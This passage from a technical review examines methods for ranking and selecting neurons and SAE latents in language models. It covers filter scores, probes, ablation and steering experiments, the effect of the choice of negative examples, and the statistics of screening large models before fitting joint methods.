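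Some of Fan and colleagues' six voting methods seem to favour the same neurons. The L1 probe and the elastic net, which differ by one penalty term, shared up to 64% of their top neurons. In layer 1 of BERT, the mean difference shared 66% of its top neurons with the elastic net and 55% with the L1 probe. The abstract's claim that ranking methods share over 60% of their neurons is true of the best-matching pairs, not of the average pair, and the L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. The mean difference and the L1 probe are related, though their procedures look very different, because on raw activations a strongly penalised L1 probe first selects the neuron with the largest mean difference. In most of Antverg and Belinkov's settings, the largest overlap between two rankings was also between the linear probe and the mean difference. Three of Fan and colleagues' six methods are therefore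 closely related, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent votes would be.

NeuronVote seems to capture stability. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the elastic net's score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while the mean difference's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons, which fits the fact that L1 selection is unstable when neurons are nearly identical.

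### AUROC against L1 in a frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared AUROC with L1 selection for finding units that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. The units were the 768 dimensions of each of BERT's 12 layers (9,216 in total), read at a special token at the start of the text. They ran the search separately for each of six generators, with 7,500 examples per generator. The L1 probe kept every dimension with a non-zero weight. The AUROC filter kept every dimension with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test, so the two sets could differ in size.

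The table gives the overlap between the two sets, measured the same way as Fan and colleagues' overlaps and averaged over 15 repeats. The fifth column is an estimate based on the averages in the other columns.

| Text from | AUROC set | L1 set | Overlap | Share of the L1 set also in the AUROC set | Accuracy lost, AUROC set | Accuracy lost, L1 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 86% | 1.02 points | 0.03 points |
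| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 18% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 71% | 6.90 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 71% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 24% | 0.28 | 1.06 |

For four of the six generators, most of the dimensions that L1 picked had also passed the AUROC filter. The AUROC set is four to thirteen times as large as the L1 set for these generators, so the overlap would be low even if the AUROC set contained the whole L1 set. For MPT, the measured overlap is 0.054 and the highest possible is 0.078. L1 mainly chose a small subset of the many individually informative dimensions, as one would expect from a method that skips near-copies. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude from the low overlaps that the two criteria select largely different neurons, but this is misleading for these four generators. The two methods mostly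 disagreed only for GPT-2 and Cohere.

The last two columns most likely show how much accuracy a probe on all 9,216 dimensions loses when the chosen dimensions are replaced with averages. The paper's appendix instead says that every dimension outside the chosen set was replaced, in which case a small drop would be a good sign. But the L1 figures are identical to those from the paper's main ablation test, which replaced the chosen dimensions. A separate test that kept only a stable version of the L1 set also lowered accuracy by about 2 points for GPT-4 and 7.5 for MPT, far more than the figures in the table. If the columns do show the effect of removing each set, removing 784 dimensions should lower accuracy more than removing 61.

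If that reading is right, the figures don't support the paper's claim that L1 matches or beats AUROC with far fewer neurons. The two methods' figures are similar only for GPT-2, where the sets are also the same size. A proper comparison would require the Pythia design, with the same k for both methods and a new probe fitted on each set. Blicharz and Grunwald refitted probes on the stable L1 dimensions, with accuracies of 86.5% to 97.2%, but not on the AUROC dimensions.

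### Combining individually ranked SAE latents

One can measure how much a group of top-ranked SAE latents improves on the best single one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by their individual F1 and combined the top N by requiring all of them to fire. Their SAEs worked on image and sentence embeddings and artificial two-dimensional data, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

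They explain geometrically why a good group can consist of mediocre latents. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single boundary can separate a concept at the edge of the data from the rest, but not a concept surrounded by others. Several boundaries together can isolate a surrounded concept, with each excluding some of its neighbours. In the artificial data, the F1 for a surrounded concept rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

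The gains varied more on real data. Using five latents raised the F1 for pictures of tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768, and using three raised the F1 for one-star Yelp reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. In very sparse SAEs, adding latents usually made results worse. Requiring one more latent to fire removes some wrong examples but also some right ones, and sparse latents often cover different parts of a concept. With ReLU, 13 of 15 concepts scored best with several latents.

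A Top-K SAE lets only the K strongest latents fire on each input. When Zhang and colleagues included these SAEs, a single Top-K latent gave the best score of all for 12 of the 15 concepts. Whether such a latent fires depends on how strongly the other latents respond, so its activation already reflects a comparison with them. Scoring it individually can therefore capture some of what a joint method would find. For the ReLU groups, a different choice of latents would probably score higher than the top N, since a latent that supplies a necessary boundary may have a low F1 by itself.

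### Why scores agree with one another and not with joint selection

When Fang and colleagues built NExT-Guard, they ranked SAE latents by signal-to-noise ratio, thresholded F1, correlation and mutual information, and found the four rankings highly consistent. This agreement doesn't show that any of the four comes close to the best set, because each scores a latent using only its own activations and the labels. If the activations are normal with equal spread in both classes, all but thresholded F1 must rank the latents identically. None of the four uses the correlations between latents, which determine which latents work well together.

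In the earlier example of two near-copies and a weaker independent neuron, all these scores would rank the two near-copies highest, although one of them and the independent neuron make a better pair.

Scores can also disagree about which neurons rank highest. At a fixed threshold, IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so ranking by IoU is the same as ranking by F1. In the last layer of BERT, Fan and colleagues found that the IoU ranking shared at most 30% of its top neurons with the mean-difference ranking. The difference from NExT-Guard probably comes from the units. Zero is a natural threshold for an SAE latent, but a dimension of BERT's representation is always somewhat active, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

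When neurons are redundant, two methods can choose sets that overlap little but predict equally well, because each can pick different members of the same group. A comparison of selection methods should therefore report both the number of shared neurons and the accuracy of a probe refitted on each set.

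## Whether high-scoring neurons are used by the model

A filter score measures only how a neuron's activation varies with the label, so a neuron can score highly even if later layers don't use it. For example, if an MLP neuron perfectly separates French from other text and we set its output vector (its column of $W_{\text{out}}$) to zero, its activations and scores stay the same, because the activations depend only on the neuron's input. But the neuron now adds nothing to the residual stream, so it has no effect on the rest of the model.

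Few trained neurons are likely to be that extreme, but some may come close. Later layers may ignore most of what a neuron writes, or use it for a purpose that merely correlates with the concept. A probe can therefore read information from a neuron that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene by changing the neuron's activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes in the expected way.

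A partial check needs only the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final stream vector into a score for each possible next token, gives the neuron's direct effect on those scores. Gurnee and colleagues did this for Pythia neurons that always activate on punctuation that ends a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lower-case ones, as expected if they help to start a new sentence. The check leaves out every effect that passes through later layers.

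### Ablation and translation in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) also intervened on multilingual BERT, using the same three rankings as in their probing experiments (linear-probe weights, greedy Gaussian selection and mean difference). For a given attribute, such as tense, they changed the top k dimensions in the representation of every word that has the attribute, and had the later layers predict the word at each position. They did not mask any words, so the unmodified model mostly had to reproduce words already in its input.

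They changed the dimensions in two ways. Ablation sets the top k to zero. Translation moves them towards another value of the attribute, for instance from past to present:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the average of dimension $j$ over words with value $z$, and $z'$ is the new value. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from β for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the last. They tried β between 1 and 12 and chose 8, so the top-ranked dimension moved by eight times the gap between the class means.

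If the predicted word changes, the later layers must have responded to the intervention, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov therefore measured the share of all predictions that changed to the right word in the wrong form, which they call "correct lemma, wrong value" (a lemma is a word's dictionary form). In a tense intervention, changing "makes" into "made" counts, but changing it into "make" or "prepared" does not.

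Ablation had little effect. In most settings, zeroing about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the error rate. With 600 to 700 zeroed, the model made many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

Translation worked much better than ablation. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the 50 dimensions with the largest mean differences changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender, which was the intended error. Ablating the same 50 dimensions produced errors in 1% of predictions, none of them of that kind.

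The table shows the share of intended changes once adding more dimensions stopped raising it noticeably. The number of dimensions at that point is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian selection | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
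| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

Across all eight combinations of language and attribute, each tested at three layers, the mean-difference ranking had the highest share of intended changes in 19 of 24 cases. It needed fewer dimensions than the linear probe's ranking in 20 cases. The main exception was English tense, where the linear probe's ranking changed slightly more words but used about twice as many dimensions. The mean-difference ranking also caused more unintended changes, which made up 12% of all predictions for Spanish gender in layer 2.

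The advantage was smaller in XLM-R, another multilingual text encoder, where the mean-difference ranking beat the linear probe's ranking in 11 of 24 cases, lost in eight and tied in five. In the probing results, however, the mean difference usually came last of the three rankings, so the ranking that gives the best probe need not give the best intervention.

### Why translation favours the mean difference

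The translation test is not neutral between the rankings, because it moves each dimension in proportion to the quantity that one of them sorts by. For an attribute with two values, let $\Delta_{(r)}$ be the mean difference of the dimension in position $r$ of a ranking. The squared length of the whole change is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} \alpha_r^2\,\Delta_{(r)}^2$$

The coefficients decrease as $r$ increases and are the same for every ranking, so this sum is largest when the dimensions with the largest $|\Delta|$ come first. The mean-difference ranking therefore makes at least as large a change as any other ranking does at every $k$. The size of this change may account for some of its lead and some of its extra unintended errors.

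Antverg and Belinkov also report that using the rankings in reverse order had no effect on the output. The test's design would produce this result for the mean-difference ranking, because the dimensions at the bottom have almost equal class means. Translation barely moves them, so it could not have had much effect even if the model relied on them heavily.

The design is defensible. A dimension with nearly the same average on masculine and feminine words cannot by itself explain much of the average difference in how the model treats them, so moving it only slightly is appropriate. The length of the change also does not fully explain the results. For English tense in layer 7 of XLM-R, the intervention moved 60 dimensions using the mean-difference ranking and 50 using the linear probe's ranking. The first change must have been at least as long as the second, yet it produced 9% intended changes,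 compared with 34% for the second.

With β = 8 for every ranking, the linear and Gaussian rankings made smaller changes at the same k, and may have needed a larger β to reach their best results. A fairer comparison would choose β separately for each ranking so that all the changes had the same length. Until someone runs that comparison, the finding supports only the claim that sorting by mean difference is a good way to choose which neurons to change when steering a model by adding mean differences.

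### The negative examples decide what a score finds

An intervention can also fail because the ranking found neurons for a different concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, the search cannot distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to all political content, such as "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to any person, because few random tokens are about people.

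Suppose there is one neuron of each kind, and each outputs 1 on what it responds to and 0 on everything else. The positive class is politicians' names. The mean differences depend on the negatives as follows.

| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Political-content neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of other people | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random tokens (1% about other people, 1% about politics) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
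| Half names of other people, half political text without names | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last choice clearly ranks the politician neuron first. AUROC, mutual information and joint selection methods have the same problem because they use the same labels. The problem gets worse as the search covers more neurons, because a larger model is more likely to contain neurons for the neighbouring concepts.

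Even in a large dataset, it is easy to miss that a neuron also activates on a second rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were other tokens, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. Suppose title tokens and heading tokens each make up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. A dataset with 1,000 title tokens and 10,000 random negatives would contain about one heading token, so a neuron that activates on both would have a precision of about 99.9%. On ordinary text, its precision would be 50%.

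### Reasoning latents that respond to a few words

The choice of negatives matters most for broad concepts such as reasoning, because reasoning text differs from other text in many ways at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested SAE latents that a filter score had picked out as reasoning latents. Their main models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The positives were worked solutions to maths problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and the negatives were ordinary text, mostly from the web. The researchers took each latent's maximum activation in each 64-token passage and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the main models, the average d of these 100 latents was between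 0.68 and 1.04.

To test whether the latents responded to reasoning or to its vocabulary, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated each latent most and inserted them into the ordinary text, such as three tokens scattered through a passage or one three-token phrase. If the insertion significantly raised the latent's activation, with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2, they classed the latent as at least weakly driven by tokens.

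Between 45% and 90% of the latents met this standard, depending on the combination. These figures are generous, because a d of 0.2 is a small effect and each latent was classified by whichever way of inserting the tokens worked best. When a d of at least 0.8 was required, the share in the main models was 23% to 66%, which is still substantial for a change of a few words that adds no reasoning.

For up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) looked for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent, and it paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the latent most, trying to keep their meaning without activating the latent. It judged that none of the 248 latents tracked reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

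A latent had to ignore superficial cues and keep responding under any paraphrase. This standard was so strict that a latent that mostly tracked reasoning could fail because of a few exceptions. The same language model wrote the counterexamples and judged whether the latent passed. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents, since many latents together might represent reasoning.

They give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose the activations on reasoning text combine a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with an equally large component that varies between pieces of reasoning and is spread over many directions. An SAE with an L1 penalty shrinks every latent towards zero by a fixed amount. If the cue has size 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.3, the cue's latent keeps 0.7. If the other component is spread over 100 directions, it has a typical size of 0.1 in each,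 so almost all of it disappears. A filter score computed on the latents would then find the cue. This argument relies on an idealised model of how an SAE encodes text and was not derived from trained SAEs, but it fits the experiments.

Token injection changes the input, so it shows what activates a latent but not how the latent affects the output. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on output in a small steering experiment. They took the three latents with the highest d on the maths data in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, and added each latent's output vector to the stream at twice the latent's maximum activation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when steering with each of the three latents. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

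Steering along two of the three latents cut accuracy on GPQA by more than 17 points, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. The latents can therefore affect the output, but probably not by changing the quality of reasoning. An accuracy of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, which suggests that the steered model often failed to give a valid answer. Steering equally strongly along an unrelated latent might do the same, and the test did not include that control.

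### Trying to control a model through its top neurons

Vankadaru and colleagues (2026) included such controls in their study of medical hallucination. After showing that probes could detect hallucination from the neurons of four models, they tried to reduce it on the 20% of questions they had held out by changing activations in a single layer. One version changed selected neurons. Two others shifted the whole activation vector, one along the difference between the class means and the other along the direction in which activations vary most. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a shift of zero strength.

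They called the resulting change in the model's output the swing. It was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, a difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger pushes did not reliably make answers more or less correct. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset after correcting for the number of tests.

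Some of the 16 tests had little chance of detecting an effect. BioMistral, for example, hallucinated on only 221 of the artificial questions about research papers, so the held-out fifth contains about 44 of these cases. The pooled result is more informative because its confidence interval excludes an advantage much above 0.01 for this kind of intervention.

The study is weaker evidence about filter scores than it first appears. The detection experiments ranked neurons by AUROC on their gate values, but the paper describes the steered neurons as those with the largest contributions to the residual stream, and lists based on the two measurements barely overlapped. The experiment therefore does not show whether the neurons with the highest AUROC would have been better or worse targets. The nature of the signal could also explain the steering result. If the neurons indicate that a question is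 difficult for the model, changing them cannot supply the missing fact.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) found that ablating high-scoring neurons can raise a style score that was expected to fall. It compared passages from Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with imitations by GPT-4, and ranked 32,768 MLP neurons in the last eight layers of GPT-2 Medium by Cohen's d. It then set top neurons in layer 21 to zero while the model continued three sentences from the story. The style score, based on short words, sentence length and commas, fell by 13% with one neuron ablated and by 8% with five, but rose by 11% with ten. With 50 ablated, it rose from 0.793 to 0.997.

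Enkhbayar suggests that the neurons may interfere with literary writing even though they activate on it. The evidence is weak. The experiment used only three prompts and no comparison with random neurons, and the score could rise for text that no reader would consider better. The largest Cohen's d is 1.4 in the abstract but 3.12 in the tables. GPT-2's normal continuation of the first prompt also closely follows Melville's own next sentence, so the ablation may have disrupted a memorised passage rather than changed the style. At most, the experiment illustrates that the sign of a mean difference does not predict the sign of an ablation effect.

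Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compare scores more systematically in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They used four rules to choose SAE latents: the mean difference, the difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information. They then steered the model by adding the output vectors of the chosen latents, weighted by their average activations. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for resolving conflicts between sources of knowledge, changing the sentiment of text and making text less toxic.

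| Selection rule | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Firing frequency | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| Frequency and mean difference | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
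| Mutual information | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

All four rules found latents that can steer the model, and none was best in every test. The mean difference did best on toxicity in both models, while mutual information and the combined rule each did best on two of the other tasks. Most differences between rules are small compared with the variation between runs, but for sentiment in Llama 2 7B the best and worst rules differ by 20 points. As in the translation test, weighting latents by their average activation may favour rules that choose latents with large activations.

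A high score did not guarantee that a latent helped. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, none of the rules improved steadily, and performance often levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B and replaced the next 50 with random draws from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way did better than the original top 100. Some would probably do so by luck, so the result shows that the order near the top is unreliable, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the better sets in advance.

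They attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar latents. Some of these may score low but still steer well. They therefore start with top-scoring latents and add those with the most similar output vectors, giving less similar latents smaller weights. This improved results in all 24 combinations of rule, task and model, by 1.4 points on average and by at most 4.5. Its success depends on the latents it starts from. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, only two of the five latents with the largest mean differences have automatic descriptions that are obviously related to toxicity. The other descriptions include medical test results and differing perspectives in relationships.

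### Conclusions from a ranking and from a failed ablation

Without an intervention, a filter ranking is evidence that the high-scoring neurons activate differently on the two classes in text like the dataset. That is enough for choosing which neurons to study. It is also enough for building a monitor, as long as the relation holds on new text, because a classifier can use a neuron that the model does not use. It does not show that the model relies on the neurons, or that changing them would change its behaviour.

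Ablating a neuron can provide evidence that the model uses it, if the effect is specific. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron in Pythia 70M that activates on French. Setting it to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% but hardly changed its loss on other text, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so it may have many other neurons that carry the same information.

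An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons each output 1 on French text, and a later neuron computes min(1, a + b) from their activations a and b. Ablating either one leaves the later neuron at 1, so each looks unnecessary, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Ablating neurons one at a time can't reveal such a pair. The top 50 neurons contain 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so ablating groups of neurons that correlate within each class is more practical than testing every combination.

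A null result can also have causes other than compensation. The neuron may already be close to zero on the test text, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. The text may not require the concept, or the measure may be too coarse to show the effect. There may also be too few examples, as in some of the medical tests.

In multilingual BERT, zeroing 50 dimensions had almost no effect on Spanish gender, but moving the same 50 towards the other gender changed more than a third of the words as intended. A null ablation can therefore be misleading, because the later layers do respond to these dimensions when their values change by a large amount. The model may still not depend on these dimensions in normal operation, since the push was up to eight times the gap between the class means, which can take activations well outside their usual range. A researcher could test this by swapping in the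 values that the same dimensions have on a real word of the other gender, which stay within the normal range, and comparing the result with the same swap on random dimensions.

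## Why the cheap scores remain the first step in scanning large models

Ablating each neuron in Pythia 6.9B to test whether the model uses it would take 524,288 runs over the test text, one per neuron. Filter scores for the same neurons take a single run, even for a hundred concepts, so they are a practical way to choose a few hundred neurons to test more carefully. Scoring each neuron alone can also work better than fitting many neurons at once when labelled examples are few.

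### One pass over the text

Storing the activations of all 524,288 neurons on one million tokens, at two bytes each, takes

$$10^6 \times 524{,}288 \times 2 \approx 1.05 \text{ terabytes}$$

The mean difference needs only each neuron's sum over the examples in each class. Cohen's d, Welch's t, correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio also need the sum of squares. For 100 concepts and two classes, at four bytes per number, these take

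$$524{,}288 \times 100 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 \approx 0.84 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The algorithm reads the text once:

1. For each concept and class, set a count $n$ to zero. For each neuron as well, set a sum $S$ and a sum of squares $Q$ to zero.
2. Run the model on a batch of text. For each labelled token, add 1 to $n$, the neuron's activation to $S$ and its square to $Q$, for the class that the token belongs to. Then discard the activations.
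3. After the last batch, compute each neuron's mean $S/n$ and variance $(Q - S^2/n)/(n-1)$ in each class.
4. Combine the means and variances into whichever scores are wanted, and sort.

If the labels of all 100 concepts cover the same tokens, the negative sums are unnecessary, because they equal the sums over all tokens minus the positive sums. Leaving them out halves the memory to 0.42 gigabytes. Rounding can also lose small activations, because a four-byte number near one million can only change in steps of about 0.06, so adding 0.02 to it has no effect. Adding up each batch separately before updating the running sum mostly avoids this, as do eight-byte sums.

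Updating the sums takes little time compared with running the model. The model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or $6.9 \times 10^{15}$ for a million tokens. The updates for 100 concepts take at most about $10^{14}$, or 1.5% as many. It would take about 6,600 concepts for scoring to need as much arithmetic as the model.

F1 and the Matthews correlation can also be computed in one pass if the threshold is fixed in advance, since they need only counts. AUROC and average precision cannot, because they depend on the ranking of a neuron's activations over the whole dataset, which a running sum does not preserve. Ross's estimate of mutual information also requires all of a neuron's activations at once, because it uses the distance from each example to its neighbours. A researcher can store one layer at a time, which takes 33 gigabytes for a million tokens in Pythia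 6.9B, but then has to rerun the model for each layer or write everything to disk.

A histogram is a compromise. It counts how many examples of each class fall into each of, say, 400 bins, and both AUROC and mutual information can be estimated from the counts. For AUROC, two examples in the same bin count as a tie, so the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_b P_b N_b$$

where $P_b$ and $N_b$ are the shares of positives and negatives in bin $b$. If no bin holds more than 1% of the negatives, the error is at most 0.005. But one 400-bin histogram per neuron, for a single concept and class, takes 0.84 gigabytes, as much as the running sums for all 100 concepts. The bins also need a range, which usually means a first pass to find each neuron's mean and standard deviation.

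Memory matters less for two common kinds of data. When labels apply to whole passages, each passage becomes one row, and storing the activations of all the neurons in Pythia 6.9B for the 28,084 European Parliament passages would take 29 gigabytes in total. SAE latents are mostly zero, and only the nonzero values need storing. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an SAE on GPT-4o with 512,000 latents, trained to have 64 active on each token. A million tokens would take about a terabyte in full, but only 0.38 gigabytes as a list of active latents and their values. At that size, every score in this report is practical to compute, so there is little reason to use only the mean difference.

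Memory does not rule out joint methods within a layer either. Greedy Gaussian selection needs the neurons' means and covariance matrix, and the matrix for one layer of Pythia 6.9B takes 1.07 gigabytes, or 34 gigabytes for all 32 layers. One matrix per layer can serve every concept whose labels cover the same tokens, because the pooled covariance within the classes is

$$\Sigma_{\text{within}} = \Sigma_{\text{all}} - p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

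where $\Delta$ is the vector of mean differences and $p$ the share of positives. A matrix for the whole model would take 1.1 terabytes. Within a layer, the greater difficulty is estimating the matrix accurately enough.

### Too many correlations for the data

A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 mean differences but 8.4 million correlations between pairs of neurons. With 200 examples, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, and a joint method can fit this noise as if it were useful structure.

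Suppose one neuron has d = 1, and 100 other neurons are unrelated to it and to the label, with 100 examples in each class. By chance, a linear combination of the 100 neurons will fit about half (100/198) of the first neuron's variance within the classes of the training data. Subtracting that combination looks like using a group of suppressor neurons. On the training data, it raises the separation from 1 to 1.42, which would mean a balanced accuracy of 76%. On new text, the subtracted combination is noise, so the separation falls to about 0.70 and accuracy to 64%, compared with 69% for the first neuron alone. With 198 unrelated neurons, the training data would appear perfectly separated.

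Bickel and Levina analysed the general case in 2004, in *Some Theory for Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*. Fisher's discriminant is the best linear classifier for two normal classes with the same covariance, but it has to estimate that covariance. They proved that when the number of variables grows faster than the number of examples, its worst-case error approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. They compared it with the independence rule, which uses each variable's mean difference and variance and treats all correlations as zero. Under conditions that keep the estimated means accurate, the worst-case error of the independence rule approaches

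$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\,D\right)$$

Here $D$ is the separation that the best classifier would achieve using the true covariance, and $K$ is an upper limit on how uneven the correlations are, measured as the ratio of the standardised variables' variance along their most variable direction to their variance along their least variable direction. For uncorrelated variables $K$ is 1, and the formula gives the error of the best classifier.

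The suppressor pair from earlier reaches this worst case exactly. Its two neurons have a correlation of 0.9, so $K = 1.9/0.1 = 19$, and $D$ is 2.29. The formula gives an error of 31%, the same as neuron 1 alone, while the best classifier's error is 13%. Ignoring correlations can therefore more than double the error, but the increase is bounded as long as $K$ is. Real layers contain many near-copies, which make $K$ large and the guarantee weak.

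Fan and Fan showed in 2008, in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, that the independence rule can also do no better than guessing when it uses every neuron, because errors in the estimated means accumulate. Suppose one neuron of 4,096 has d = 1 and the rest are useless and independent, again with 100 examples per class. Each estimated mean difference has a standard error of 0.14. That is small for one neuron, but it gives the 4,095 useless neurons small random weights, and their combined noise lowers the separation from 1 to about 0.11 and accuracy from 69% to 52%. Fan and Fan therefore rank the variables by t-statistic, which is the same as ranking by Cohen's d, and apply the independence rule only to the top of the list. They give conditions under which the ranking keeps all the important variables, and they choose the length of the list by minimising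 an upper bound on the classification error.

These theorems concern unpenalised rules, and most probes of language models have a penalty. An L2 penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ on logistic regression keeps the weights small. When $\lambda$ is large, the solution is close to

$$w_j \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,\Delta_j$$

so every weight is proportional to the neuron's mean difference. A heavily penalised joint fit is therefore almost the mass-mean probe, which also ignores correlations. A lighter penalty allows the fit to use correlations, and choosing the penalty on validation data is a way to find out how much of that the sample supports.

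This may be why a joint fit can be competitive on small samples. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 on their 113 tasks. They took a set of ordinary methods on the raw activations, including L2-penalised logistic regression, added probes on SAE latents selected by mean difference, and used validation data to choose among them. Adding the SAE probes gave no average improvement at any size. The comparison changes the representation as well as the selection, so it is not a clean test of filtering. It is still evidence against assuming that a short list of high-scoring units will beat a penalised probe on all units when examples are scarce. The case for the filter is stronger when the aim is to find particular neurons, because the penalised probe on all units does not produce a short list.

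### A fast filter followed by a joint method

A filter can cut half a million neurons to a number that a joint method can handle with the available data and memory. After their comparison on Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast heuristics to find the relevant neurons and layers, then an exact method to improve and verify the choice. They recommend the mean difference alone when an experiment has to be extremely fast or very broad.

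Adaptive thresholding is recommended when the researcher wants sets of many different sizes. It starts by fitting a logistic regression with both L1 and L2 penalties to a shortlist of neurons. It keeps the neurons with the largest weights, fits a new regression on those alone, and repeats until few neurons remain. With a halving schedule, going from 1,024 neurons to one takes 11 fits. Because each fit recalculates the weights, a neuron whose weight was small only because a near-copy shared it can gain weight once the near-copy is dropped, provided that the neuron has not been dropped first.

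*Sure Independence Screening for Ultrahigh Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) gives conditions under which the filter is likely to keep every important variable. The paper considers a linear regression in which only a few of a huge number of variables have non-zero coefficients. Its method ranks the variables by absolute correlation with the response and keeps the top $n-1$ or $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Fan and Lv proved that, under their conditions, the probability that the shortlist contains every relevant variable approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the number of variables grows exponentially with a power of $n$. The shortlist may also contain many irrelevant variables, which the joint method removes afterwards.

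The theorem has three main conditions besides some on the distribution of the data:

- Each relevant variable has a coefficient that is not too small for the sample size.
- The variables are not too strongly correlated overall.
- Each relevant variable has a covariance with the response by itself, and this covariance is not negligible relative to its coefficient.

The third condition excludes suppressor neurons and the members of XOR pairs. In Fan and Lv's own counterexample, the response is

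$$Y = 5X_1 + 5X_2 + 5X_3 - 15\sqrt{\rho}\,X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_4$ has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with every other variable and all the others have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. The first three terms give $X_4$ a covariance of $15\sqrt{\rho}$ with $Y$, and the fourth takes away exactly that amount. With $\rho = 0.5$, $X_4$ has the largest coefficient in the equation (−10.6) and no correlation with the response, so the filter will almost certainly drop it.

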